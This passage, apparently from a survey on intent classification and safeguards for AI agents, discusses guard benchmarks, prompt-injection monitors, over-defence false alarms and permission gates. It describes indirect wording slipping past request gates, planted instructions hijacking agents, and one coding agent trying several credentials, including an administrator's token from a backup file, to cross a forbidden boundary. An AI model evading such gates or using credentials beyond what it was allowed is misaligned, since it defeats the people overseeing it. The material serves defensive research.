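The methods also differed on prompts that mixed mathematics and code in known proportions, where the "mathematics" score was meant to match the share of mathematics in the prompt. With Qwen3-1.7B, VecStat's typical error was 0.12 when the code came first and 0.09 when the mathematics came first. The network trained on averaged activations had errors of 0.25 and 0.18, and NormStat had errors of 0.22 and 0.21, so only VecStat was clearly better than the network. Risk scores shouldn't match proportions in this way, because a message that is 95% harmless conversation and 5% a request for a fraudulent transfer shouldn't get a risk score of 0.05.

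### The same requests, direct and indirect

*HRGuard* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) is closer to agent requests, since it studies agents that help a user manipulate someone in a relationship. Its benchmark contains 500 five-turn conversations with direct wording and 500 matched ones with indirect wording. In each half, 250 users seek to manipulate someone and 250 are possible victims seeking help.

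HRGuard doesn't train a classifier to ignore wording. A language model scores each turn for signs of manipulation, and the system keeps a running total that fades over time:

$$c_t = \max(0,\ 0.85\,c_{t-1} + r_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the score for the current turn. The system refuses once a single turn reaches 5 or the total reaches 6, and also for certain serious signs. Three turns that each score 3 give totals of 3, 5.6 and 7.7, so the third triggers a refusal even though no single turn would. One gate applies this rule to the user's requests and another to the agent's replies.

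The table gives the share of manipulative conversations in which the agent provided harmful help, as a range over four language models.

| Defence | Direct wording | Indirect wording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% to 88% | 71% to 89% |
| General safety instruction to the agent | 10% to 77% | 31% to 72% |
| Gate on requests | 0% | 5% to 12% |
| Gate on replies | 0% to 0.8% | 0% to 0.4% |

Indirect wording occasionally got past the request gate but almost never got past the reply gate. This is consistent with what Liu and colleagues suspect, that attacks change prompts more than replies. However the user words the request, a reply that helps with manipulation still has to contain that help.

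The near-zero figures probably make the gates look better than they are. GPT-4o-mini scored the turns for the gates and also judged the final outcomes. In a larger comparison of eight models, each gate failed almost completely on one model that isn't among these four. The system also had information on which users were victims and exempted them. When Tan and colleagues removed that information in tests with two models, the gate wrongly blocked 5% and 8% of the victims' conversations. They don't present the indirect half as a test of general robustness to attacks, since nobody revised its wording in response to the gates.

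### Training on attacks and certifying labels

Adversarial training looks for the wordings on which a classifier does worst and trains on those. With $\theta$ for the classifier's weights and $L$ for the loss, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{x' \in R(x)} L\bigl(f_\theta(x'),\,y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The inner part finds the wording with the highest loss, and the outer part adjusts the weights to lower it. Unlike the paraphrase method, this uses the correct label $y$, so a harmful request keeps the label "high risk" even if the classifier currently passes most of its wordings. The inner part is difficult because no search covers all of $R(x)$, so developers train on the worst wordings their search finds.

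Training can also teach a classifier to react to the wrong features. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a detector that screens web pages for two kinds of agent. Fine-tuning the detector on the benchmark's own attack pages cut the share of runs in which an attack took over the agent from 91.5% and 87.0% to zero. But on similar pages with legitimate notices in place of the attacks, false alarms rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for one agent and 76.7% for the other. The detector had apparently learned to react to the notices themselves. A defence that stops a fixed set of attacks can also fail against attackers who adapt to it.

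Certified robustness means proving that a label will hold instead of searching for inputs that change it. For text, the designer typically lists permitted substitutes for each word and tries to prove that no combination of them changes the label. A ten-word request with three substitutes for each word has $4^{10}$, or about a million, versions, but the proof doesn't need to check them one by one.

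Suppose a simple classifier gives each word a number and labels a request "high risk" if the total is above zero. The total for one request is 3.0. For each word, the designer finds the substitute that lowers the total most, and these reductions add up to 2.2. The lowest possible total is therefore 0.8, so no combination of substitutes changes the label. For a neural network, certification methods can compute upper and lower bounds through each layer. The bounds widen from layer to layer, so these methods may fail to certify a request even when no substitution would change its label.

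Such a certificate covers only the listed substitutions, not changes to sentence structure, added context, or requests whose aim is implied or spread over several messages. It also wouldn't cover the indirect conversations in HRGuard or the disguised problems from Chen and colleagues. A substitution can also change what a request seeks, in which case the certificate requires the same label for two requests that should have different ones.

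### False alarms on alarming words

A designer can also reduce downgrades by making the classifier more likely to label requests as risky, but it will then also flag more requests from honest users. *InjecGuard* (2024) describes one form of this error, which it calls over-defence, in which a detector labels harmless text as an attack because it contains words that are common in attacks. The paper attributes the problem to detectors learning to predict the label from single words. One of its examples is ProtectAI-v2, the detector that flagged 46% of such harmless prompts in Biswas's test.

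A classifier that relies on alarming words as a shortcut can flag an innocent request that contains them and pass a harmful one that doesn't.

Lek and colleagues measured how false alarms change with the number of alarming words in a harmless prompt. Granite Guardian flagged 1.8% of prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. Over the same range, Qwen3Guard went from 0% to 3.5% and WildGuard from 0.9% to 2.7%. Each group had only about 113 prompts, so Granite Guardian's increase was from 2 prompts to 12. LLaDA-Guard, which scores how well each label predicts the text, flagged none. ShieldGemma also flagged none, but it missed half of the harmful items in Hu's comparison, so a lack of false alarms doesn't show that a guard can tell harmless prompts from harmful ones.

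A fair test of training therefore needs both rewordings that keep the aim, where the label should stay the same, and edits that change the aim but keep most of the words, where the label should change. Pinneri and Louizos's flip rate covers only the rewordings.

### Specialised filters and general models

GPT-5's result on the disguised mathematics problems suggests a different remedy: using a model that understands more instead of training a small one to resist rewording. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) compared five specialised filters with six general language models that they simply asked whether a prompt was harmful. The test set had 990 plainly worded prompts and more than 5,000 altered versions. A quarter of their score is for detecting plain harmful prompts, a quarter for detecting altered ones and half for avoiding false alarms on harmless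 prompts.

All six general models scored higher than all five filters. GPT-4 came first with 0.926, catching about 87% of both plain and altered harmful prompts with 1.5% false alarms. The best filter, NeMo, scored 0.820 with 18.9% false alarms, and it was itself a prompted general model, the older GPT-3.5. LLM Guard, a filter from ProtectAI, caught about 80% of the altered prompts but almost none of the plain ones. (The paper's main table gives these two figures the other way round. Its results by type of harm show that the column headings must be swapped.)

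The design favours the general models in two ways. GPT-4 helped label the prompts, although people reviewed the harmful ones, and some of the filters are designed to catch jailbreaks rather than plainly worded harm. The results are also old, as the tests date from January and February 2025, according to the team's post, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a successor benchmark with 33 systems, gives less one-sided results. It found no significant difference in detection between the best specialised and general systems on plainly worded requests. The specialised Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% with no false alarms, and the general model gpt-oss-120b caught 93.5% with 0.3% false alarms. The specialised systems were about five times as fast.

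The general models did clearly better on jailbreak prompts. The benchmark includes harmless requests disguised in the same ways as the harmful ones, and the median specialised system flagged 50.4% of them, compared with 14.2% for the general models. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the harmful requests but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless ones, so it was mostly detecting the disguise. This would be less of a fault for any company that wants to block all requests disguised in these ways.

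Specialised detectors did better than general models on prompt injection. PIGuard caught 92.1% of the attacks with 0.3% false alarms, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. But the general models were asked about harm, and asking them about injected instructions might have narrowed the gap.

Building the benchmark also tested rewording by accident. In an early run, a small Mistral model caught about 97% of the harmful requests, and the team noticed that another Mistral model had written 380 of them. After a different model paraphrased those 380, the score fell to 94%. The drop equals roughly 9% of the paraphrased requests, and no other system's score changed much. The small Mistral model had apparently recognised a familiar style as well as harmful content.

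A stronger general model doesn't necessarily miss fewer attacks. Waibl and colleagues compared six pairs of older and newer, or smaller and larger, models on jailbreaks. In five pairs the newer or larger model had fewer false alarms, but in three of those it also caught fewer attacks. GPT-5.4, for instance, flagged 12.5% of the harmless prompts and 86.4% of the attacks, compared with 15.9% and 90.5% for GPT-5.2. A bank that made such an upgrade would needlessly check fewer honest customers but let more harmful requests through.

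## Whether the text of a request reveals its intent

Better training and stronger models can help a classifier find the correct label only if the request contains enough information to determine it. Whether it does depends on what "intent" means, and people who work on agents use the word to mean three things.

### Three meanings of intent

The task is what the request asks the agent to do, such as explaining an email. The user's purpose is what the user hopes to achieve with the result. The deployment purpose is the job for which an organization runs the agent. The vocabulary is just as unsettled in research on search engines. *Rules, Resources, and Restrictions* (2026) reports that "query intent", "search intent" and "user goal" are all in use, and that short requests make it hard to identify the larger task behind a search.

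Suppose an employee forwards a suspicious email to an agent and writes, "Explain what this email is trying to make an AI assistant do." This is ordinary work for a security-analysis agent but out of scope for a travel-planning agent, even if the employee has a good reason for asking. A classifier given only that sentence can identify the task but not whether this agent should do it. The company can tell the classifier what the agent's job is, because it chose that job, but it often has no way of knowing the user's purpose.

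The deployment purpose can have several layers. *Governing AI Agent Behavior* (Copty, Haiby and Hen, 2026) describes a developer who builds a travel assistant that recommends destinations and writes itineraries. A company then gives it the role of helping customers travelling to France, forbids it to take bookings or payments, and requires it to refer multi-country trips to a human. A request for an itinerary through France and Italy fits the developer's design but not the role, so the agent should refer it to a human. The paper ranks company policy first, then the role, the developer's design, and the user's request.

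### Identical requests from different users

The example of the customer's accountant showed that a classifier can't separate two situations if it receives the same input in both. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a common case, in which a request to find vulnerabilities in code may come from a developer who wants to fix them or from someone who wants to exploit them.

Suppose 1,000 users send this request with the same code. The work is legitimate for 900 of them, and the other 100 have no right to test the code. A calibrated classifier gives every request a score of 0.90 for "legitimate", because 90% of the requests with this text are legitimate. The agent makes 100 mistakes if it acts on all the requests and 900 if it refuses them all.

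More information can help separate the 900 legitimate users from the other 100. Suppose the company has a verified record of who owns the code, and it correctly confirms 810 of the legitimate users but wrongly confirms 5 of the others. The table shows the calibrated scores with this record.

| Record | Legitimate | Not legitimate | Calibrated score for "legitimate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not used | 900 | 100 | 0.90 |
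| Confirms the user | 810 | 5 | 0.994 |
| Doesn't confirm the user | 90 | 95 | 0.49 |

If a wrong action costs 50 and a staff check costs 1 and is always correct, acting on every request costs 5,000 and checking every request costs 1,000. With the record, the agent can act on the 815 confirmed requests and send the other 185 to staff, which costs 435 (5 wrong actions at 50 each, plus 185 checks). The record also lowers the best possible Brier score from 0.090 to about 0.051.

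The correct score also depends on who can send requests to the agent, so a designer who copies a calibrated classifier from one agent to another may have to recalibrate it even if the requests are worded the same.

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, builds this reasoning into the document that sets out how it wants Claude to behave. It recommends imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message and choosing the best response to all of them, as a policy. Let $q$ be the share who would misuse the help, $h$ the harm each of them would do and $b$ the benefit to each of the others. Helping is then worthwhile if

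$$(1-q)\,b > q\,h, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \frac{h}{b} < \frac{1-q}{q}$$

If 90% of the people sending a request are benign and 10% would misuse the help, the agent should help when the harm from one misuse is less than nine times the benefit to one benign user. If only one user in a million would misuse it, the harm must be less than 999,999 times the benefit. This fits Anthropic's view that Claude should decline some very dangerous tasks even if only one user in a million would misuse the help, and may help with other tasks even if most of the people asking have bad intentions, because they could do little damage.

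Users often give a reason for their request, which adds information only if false reasons are less common than true ones. Anthropic says Claude usually can't verify these reasons but should still take them into account, partly because a person who lies to get help bears some of the responsibility for what follows. This may be a sensible way to assign blame, but it doesn't protect a bank's customers. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, objects that attackers can easily make up the context a system infers from a request. Once attackers learn that a reason works, they will add it to their requests, and the classifier will score requests with that reason as more likely to be legitimate than they are.

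Models also respond inconsistently to stated reasons. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) keeps the task fixed while changing the stated intent, and reports that models can look safe on average yet behave inconsistently across versions of the same task. Some changed their behavior after minor paraphrases. (The paper calls this a calibration problem, but it means fitting the amount of help to the intent, not matching confidence to accuracy.)

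The limit applies only to requests whose wording leaves their purpose ambiguous, and it's unclear how common these are. In AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a model without access to context will both miss misuse and refuse innocent requests. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of their points but rejects the general conclusion because some safety measures work best in the model and others in the surrounding system. High accuracy on ordinary safety benchmarks doesn't show whether text reveals intent, because the labels usually come from people or models that read the same text as the classifier.

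### What an intent profile contains

The most direct test of added context is by Copty and colleagues, who add their intent profile, a summary of the deployment purpose, to the classifier's input. It has five parts:

- the agent's mission and what counts as success
- the tasks and workflows it may carry out
- the tools it may use, and under what conditions
- the data it may use, and for what purposes
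- what it must never do, and when it must refuse or hand over

A language model extracts the profile once per agent. It starts with the agent's configuration, which lists its instructions, tools, workflows and knowledge sources. It then adds the company's policies and the agent's role, and resolves conflicts by the order of precedence. A lower layer can fill in details that a higher one leaves open but can't permit anything a higher one forbids.

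The classifier reads the profile, the request, the earlier conversation and any tool output, and assigns one of four labels. The table gives examples of the labels for the France travel agent.

| Label | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | The interaction has an explicit attack objective | An attempt to obtain other customers' records |
| Benign | No attack, and the request fits the profile | A request for a weekend itinerary in Lyon |
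| Abusive | No attack and a poor fit, and the user is deliberately repurposing the agent | A persistent effort to use the agent as a free programming tool |
| Out-of-scope | No attack and a poor fit, without deliberate repurposing | A stray question about a tax return |

The classifier first checks for an attack objective, so an attack counts as malicious even if it uses only tasks that the profile allows.

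The difference between "abusive" and "out-of-scope" is the user's purpose, which the profile doesn't contain, so the classifier still has to infer it from the conversation. It also has to infer the purpose of a malicious user who asks for something the agent normally does and conceals why. A profile can show that a request doesn't belong with the travel agent, but if the agent's job is to check code, the profile can't separate the 900 legitimate requests for a code check from the other 100.

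### The benchmark of 887 requests

For their benchmark, Copty and colleagues chose each example's agent, action, label and difficulty before generating any text. GPT-5.4 then wrote matching company policies, agent configurations and conversations. A different model, Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, scored each example twice on criteria such as whether the label was correct, and both scores had to be at least 4 out of 5 on every criterion. Of 1,000 examples, 887 passed this and an automatic format check. They cover 35 agents, with 237 benign, 239 out-of-scope, 226 abusive and 185 malicious examples. In a manual review of 100 of these, 98 had the right label.

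DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the classifier in all three main conditions, which differed only in the information it received about the agent. In the raw-context condition, it received the policies, role and configuration used to build the profile, in their original form. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the four labels.

| Information given | Macro-F1 | Malicious | Abusive | Out-of-scope | Benign |
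|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction only | 43% | 41% | 70% | 2% | 60% |
| Interaction and raw context | 45% | 50% | 57% | 8% | 64% |
| Interaction and profile | 79% | 72% | 86% | 76% | 82% |

Without information about the agent, the classifier almost never recognised an out-of-scope request, as the argument about missing facts predicts. Adding the facts in raw form raised macro-F1 by only 2 points. The profile added another 34 points (95% CI 29.5 to 39.0), even though a reader could work out everything in it from the raw documents. Most of the improvement therefore came from presenting the information in a more usable form. In the raw-context condition, the classifier labelled most out-of-scope requests "benign", perhaps because the documents didn't highlight what the agent was not for. An F1 of 8% is low for a strong model that was given the policies, and a better prompt might have raised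 it without a profile.

For an agent, some of these errors matter more than others. With the profile, the share of malicious examples that the classifier labeled correctly rose by 41.6 percentage points, almost entirely because it stopped labeling them "abusive". That correction makes no difference to the user if the agent refuses both malicious and abusive requests, but correcting an out-of-scope request's label from "benign" does change what the agent does.

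The benchmark can't show how often a real attacker's purpose would be visible, because its validation step rejected any example that didn't give enough evidence for its label. This removed most of the cases in which words and context leave the purpose unclear. The effect was strongest for attacks. Each label started with 250 examples, and 65 malicious ones failed, compared with 11 out-of-scope ones.

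MAI-Thinking-1 also both filtered the examples and extracted the profiles. Any bias in how it interpreted an agent's boundaries would therefore affect both, which could favor the profile condition. Copty and colleagues used DeepSeek as the classifier to avoid overlap with the model that wrote the examples, but the overlap between filtering and profile extraction remains. They also tested their own method, and they used short synthetic summaries rather than the scattered and sometimes contradictory documents of a real company.

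Copty and colleagues also tested how a simulated agent behaved when they used the profile to rewrite or block parts of each interaction before the agent saw it. The agent fully refused 85% of out-of-scope requests, compared with 49% without protection and 67% with DataFilter, an existing tool that strips planted instructions from text. It fully refused 66% of malicious requests with either method. The profile method also reduced the share of benign requests that the agent completed from 97% to 91%. These results are consistent with the idea that a profile mainly helps with requests outside the agent's job.

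### Judging what the agent did

An agent's actions can provide evidence of intent that is missing from the request. Copty and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a simulated environment with four agents for office work, travel, banking and messaging. In the attacked runs, the agent read material containing an instruction to pursue a different goal. A program, rather than a language model, then set the correct labels by checking the tool calls and the state of the environment to see whether the agent had carried out that goal.

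The test had 10,536 usable runs. The attack succeeded in 2,480, failed in 7,959 and was absent from the other 97. Each monitor read the request, the tool calls and their results, the changes to the environment and the final answer, then scored the run from 0 to 1. It had to give high scores to successful attacks and low scores to everything else, including runs in which the agent ignored the planted instruction. GPT-4o served as both the agent and the monitor.

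| Monitor | AUROC | Precision at 0.5 | Recall at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of the run only | 0.843 | 65.3% | 70.1% |
| With raw agent configuration | 0.897 | 68.4% | 91.4% |
| AlignmentCheck | 0.909 | 95.9% | 91.2% |
| With intent profile | 0.949 | 75.9% | 93.3% |

AlignmentCheck is an open-source monitor that compares an agent's actions with the user's request instead of with the deployment purpose. Precision is the share of flagged runs that were successful attacks, and recall is the share of successful attacks that the monitor flagged.

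AUROC here is the chance that a successful attack scores higher than another run. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure calibration. Squaring every score would leave the AUROC unchanged, but an attack's score of 0.6 would drop to 0.36 and no longer reach a threshold of 0.5. Copty and colleagues chose AUROC as their main measure partly because the monitors' scores weren't on a common scale.

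The choice matters because AlignmentCheck did better at the fixed threshold. The published figures imply about 100 false alarms for AlignmentCheck and more than 700 for the profile monitor, among roughly 8,000 runs without a successful attack. Raising the profile monitor's threshold would probably reduce its false alarms. Copty and colleagues report that it was particularly strong at low false alarm rates. AlignmentCheck normally answers yes or no. They modified it to produce a score, which may have hurt its ranking.

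AlignmentCheck's two results together also show confident misses. The attacks it caught at a threshold of 0.5 scored above nearly all the other runs, which alone accounts for about 0.90 of its 0.909 AUROC. The roughly 220 attacks it missed must therefore have scored below most of the runs in which no attack succeeded. Lowering the threshold would have caught few of these attacks without also flagging a large share of those runs.

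AgentDojo treats the user as honest, so the test shows that a profile helps detect planted instructions, but not whether it helps detect users with hidden purposes. Almost all the negative examples were failed attacks, so the test also provides little evidence about false alarms in ordinary use. Even if a monitor had flagged none of the 97 runs without an attack, its actual false alarm rate on such runs could be about 3%. These monitors also judged completed runs, when a banking agent would already have sent the money. To prevent harm, a monitor has to assess a proposed action before the agent carries it out, with less evidence than it would have afterwards. Some commercial products already check actions at that stage, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes.

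For models that answer in text, OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, found that a model trained to refuse harmful requests could reject one wording and fully answer another that sought exactly the same information. They call intent "relatively subjective" and train the model on the safety of its reply instead. During training, each reply gets a helpfulness score $h$ and a safety score $s$, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

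$$r = h \cdot s$$

A complete but risky answer with $h = 1$ and $s = 0.2$ earns 0.2, while a general answer with $h = 0.6$ and $s = 1$ earns 0.6. The model can therefore learn to give the general answer without inferring why the user asked.

Yuan and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in otherwise matched models, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The new training made replies safer when a request had both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe otherwise. OpenAI was testing its own method and used another model to judge the replies. The approach suits harms that depend on how much detail a reply contains. It helps less when the harm depends on facts outside the reply, such as whether an accountant still has permission to receive an account summary.

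### The price of more context

Evidence about a user's purpose is more intrusive than a profile of the agent, which needs no personal information about users. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, users who want help with high-risk security work can verify their identity, and companies can request access for a whole team. Wybitul proposes requiring confirmation from the user's institution for high-risk subjects such as advanced virology, with no check for most requests. He acknowledges that this would reduce privacy, add friction and make access unequal. Independent researchers would presumably be affected most. His proposal is untested, and an employee with valid credentials can still commit fraud, because credentials establish identity rather than intent.

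Extra context also takes time to read. Copty and colleagues reduce this time by extracting the profile once and updating it only when the agent's configuration or the policies change. The classifier still has to run on every interaction. They suggest that a smaller, faster model could do this with a profile, but they haven't tested it.

More context can also give an attacker more text to influence. Besides the profile, the classifier reads earlier messages and tool output, and other people can add text to both. It needs this material because 81 of the 185 malicious examples in the benchmark arrived through such indirect channels, and a classifier that read only the current request would miss the evidence. A designer can keep the profile separate from text that outsiders can write, but the profile can still be wrong if someone alters its sources. Copty and colleagues assume that attackers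 can't alter the policies, the agent's configuration or the extraction process. In a company where many employees can edit the documents behind a profile, one changed sentence could make a forbidden task look like part of the agent's job in every later request.

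## What a label should be allowed to authorise

Even with an intent profile, a classifier will get some labels wrong. The harm from these errors depends on how common harmful requests are and on what a label lets the agent do.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a bank's agent receives 1,000,000 requests, of which one in 1,000 is harmful. If its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it raises 950 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, so fewer than 9% of its alarms are correct.

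*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives a formula for this share, the precision:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}$$

Here $b$ is the base rate (the share of requests that are harmful), $r$ is the recall, and $f$ is the false alarm rate. In the table, $r$ is fixed at 95% and $f$ at 1%, and only $b$ varies.

| Harmful requests | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Harmful requests missed |
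|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99.0% | 25,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49.0% | 500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% | 50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 5 |

Many public test sets resemble the first row, because about half of their items are harmful. A bank's ordinary traffic is probably closer to the last two rows.

Alarms can be useful even when their precision is low. If a staff check costs 1 and a harmful action costs 50, as in the cost rule for thresholds, checking is worthwhile when more than one alarm in 50 is right. Staff should therefore check every alarm when one request in 1,000 is harmful, but not when one in 10,000 is. Refusing every flagged request is harder to justify, since at the one-in-1,000 rate the bank would refuse 9,990 honest requests to stop 950 harmful ones.

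A low base rate also makes the "low risk" label look better than it is. At one harmful request in 1,000, the classifier labels 989,060 requests "low risk" and 50 of them are harmful, so the label is right 99.995% of the time. But labeling every request "low risk" would be right 99.9% of the time.

Tests of real detectors show the same drop in precision. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. It would raise about 12 false alerts for each true one if 2% of agent runs were attacks, and about 250 if 0.1% were. Precision also depended on which harmless runs were in the test, because several detectors flagged difficult harmless runs more often than ordinary ones.

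*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports precision of 97% to 99% in tests where 87% of the runs had failed. With a 1% failure rate, the main detector's precision would be about 6%. The paper recommends setting the threshold by how many alarms staff can handle.

### What Snowflake found when it checked its alarms

Snowflake, a data and AI company, reviewed 610 agent sessions that its own detector had flagged in internal data. Reviewers confirmed 21 as dangerous, judged 561 to be authorised engineering or security work, classed 2 as possible detections, and needed more context for the other 26. Precision was therefore 3.4%, or 8.0% if all 28 unresolved cases were dangerous.

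These are a vendor's internal figures, and Snowflake says they don't represent accuracy in production. Because the detector chose which sessions were reviewed, the review can't show how many dangerous sessions the detector missed or how common such sessions were. A precision of 3.4% could mean that dangerous sessions were very rare, that the detector flagged far too many sessions, or both.

Most of the flagged sessions were false alarms, set off by legitimate work that looked risky, such as checking permissions or reviewing security. Snowflake found that the model's confidence was a poor substitute for knowing who had authorised the work. Sophos, a security company, describes a similar problem in telemetry from June 2026, where ordinary activity by AI agents triggered rules meant to detect intruders.

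Allowing a classifier to miss more dangerous actions can greatly reduce its false alarms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions. A fast first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage rechecked all flagged actions and cut the false alarm rate to 0.4% on 10,000 real actions, but the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%.

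That 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could be from about 8% to 30%. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, about 17% of the classifier's blocks would be correct. A wrong block does little harm in this system, because the agent receives the reason and can try another approach. The system turns to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up proposed code changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A separate record of what the user has permitted would leave less for the classifier to infer.

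### Permissions that hold whatever the label

A designer can attach permissions to users, tools and data instead of to labels. For example, a bank's payment system can reject any transfer to a payee the customer hasn't confirmed, even if the classifier labels the request "low risk" with a score of 0.999.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports a small test of coding agents. With neutral instructions and no outside gate, the agents crossed a forbidden boundary in 4 of 60 runs. With a gate outside the model, they tried to cross one in 5 of 90 steps, and the gate stopped every attempt. In one step, an agent made seven attempts using several credentials, including an administrator's token from a backup file. The numbers are too small to compare the agents, and the paper's preset analysis was inconclusive.

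CaMeL, Fides and AgentSpec all enforce rules outside the model, but they guarantee different things.

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, divides the work between two language models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that one model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The other reads untrusted material, such as emails, and can't call tools. An interpreter runs the plan and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in code uses these records to allow or deny the call. An instruction hidden in an email can therefore corrupt a value, such as a name, but can't add steps to the plan.

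Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on the 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. Their figures imply that it completed 49 tasks, failed 22 because the plan was inadequate, and blocked 26. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give a completion rate of 67% on the same benchmark, but they cite a different paper for it.

CaMeL also needs a policy for everything the designer wants to prevent. In another test, by Nikolaou and colleagues, a user told a security agent to skip the usual approval and disconnect a computer from the network. A simplified version of CaMeL allowed the plan because its only policies concerned untrusted data. The researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL can't naturally express, so this result is unsurprising.

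Their extension, CaMeLoT, caught the plan by checking every possible path through it before the agent called any tool. However, its rule required only a request for approval before the plan disconnected the computer. A plan that disconnected the computer even after approval was refused would apparently pass, unless the approval tool stopped it.

Fides labels data by secrecy and trustworthiness, and checks each tool call against those labels. Costa and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent, 21 against Fides with its policy checks switched off, and none with the checks on. The guarantee covers only direct flows of data, so an observer might still learn something from the order in which the agent calls its tools.

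The checks in Fides made the agent much less useful. Without attacks, the ordinary agent completed 98.8% of the banking tasks, compared with 52.5% for Fides with its checks on. Many of these tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but once the agent had read the untrusted file, the rules blocked most banking actions. If a customer asked the agent to pay an attached bill, the rules could block the payment even if the bill was genuine.

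The perfect result against attacks also depended on correct data labels. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company wouldn't know the attacks in advance. It could mark all outside data as untrusted, but the agent would then probably complete even fewer tasks.

AgentSpec enforces rules that users write, such as requiring confirmation before a transfer. Wang and colleagues tested it on a simulated household robot. The robot carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category without the rules, and none in any of the ten categories with them. Its completion rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%, and checking a rule took a few milliseconds at most.

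Wang and colleagues wrote these rules by hand from descriptions of the hazards, so the test doesn't show how well the rules would cover hazards nobody had described. When a language model wrote rules for a coding agent, they caught 87% of the risky programs, but some of the rules were too narrow and protected only the configuration files named in the examples. A rule for the robot was too broad and banned all pouring, which would stop the robot from watering a plant.

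Someone also has to maintain the rules. Tallam and Miller warn that a company with hundreds of tools could end up with duplicate and inconsistent policies. They also point out that CaMeL's second model adds delay, which could exceed ten seconds when it reads ten emails.

CaMeL, like Fides, trusts the user's own request, so the bank still needs permissions that limit what each customer may do.

### Letting a model propose the permissions

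Fixed permissions are hard to apply when an agent comes up with a task no one planned for. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (Fleming, Kundu and Kompella, 2025) proposes a design in which the agent submits its goal to a language model acting as a judge. The judge proposes a list of tools and what the agent may do with each one. The system then decides whether to grant those permissions automatically.

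Every tool has a risk score $\rho(s)$, which the company sets in advance. In the paper's examples, the composite risk $R$ is the highest score among the proposed tools. The judge also produces an uncertainty estimate $v$ between 0 and 1, where values near 1 mean high uncertainty. The system approves the plan only if

$$R \le \theta_{\text{risk}} \quad \text{and} \quad v \le \theta_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

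Otherwise, it sends the plan to a person. Fleming and colleagues give two scenarios, with a risk threshold of 8.0 and an uncertainty threshold of 0.6. In the first, an agent proposes to respond to an attack by changing a firewall (risk 9.5) and restoring a database (risk 7.0). The composite risk is 9.5 and the uncertainty is 0.75, so a security analyst has to approve the plan. In the second, an agent proposes to count new sales leads and post the total in a company chat. The risk is 3.0 and the uncertainty is 0.10, so the system approves the plan.

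Fleming and colleagues report no experiments, use two hypothetical scenarios, and leave calibration of the uncertainty estimate to future work. They suggest measuring how much the judge's plans vary across repeated runs, or how much several judges disagree. But in the workflow they describe, the judge reflects on the request and states its uncertainty. Earlier results on stated confidence show that such a number can stay almost the same whether or not the answer is right.

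A calibrated estimate wouldn't make the example threshold safe either. If $v$ were the true probability that a plan is wrong, the system would approve a low-risk plan with a 55% chance of being wrong.

The risk score protects better against a confident mistake, because it can force a human review however confident the judge is. This works only if the judge cannot lower the score, but in the proposed design the judge calculates the composite risk itself. It would be safer for an ordinary program to take the highest risk score among the proposed tools.

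Taking the maximum also ignores dangerous combinations. If reading customer records has a risk of 3.0 and sending messages a risk of 2.0, an agent that can do both would still score 3.0, even though it could send the records outside the company. Snowflake cites a rule from Meta that treats designs as riskiest when they combine untrusted input, private data and the ability to change things or communicate externally.

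Fleming and colleagues also suggest saving approved plans so that the system can approve identical requests without consulting the judge again. This would save time but repeat any mistaken approval until someone noticed.

### One transfer under three designs

Suppose someone has taken over a customer's online session and asks the bank's agent to send $5,000 to an account the customer has never paid. The correct label is "high risk", but the classifier labels the request "low risk". The bank could have built its agent in three ways.

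- **Label alone.** The agent sends the money whenever the label is "low risk".
- **Label plus deferral.** The agent sends the money if the label is "low risk" and the score is at least 0.95. Otherwise, it asks staff.
- **Label within fixed permissions.** The agent can send up to $200 a day to payees the customer has already confirmed. For anything else, the payment system requires confirmation on the customer's registered phone, whatever the label.

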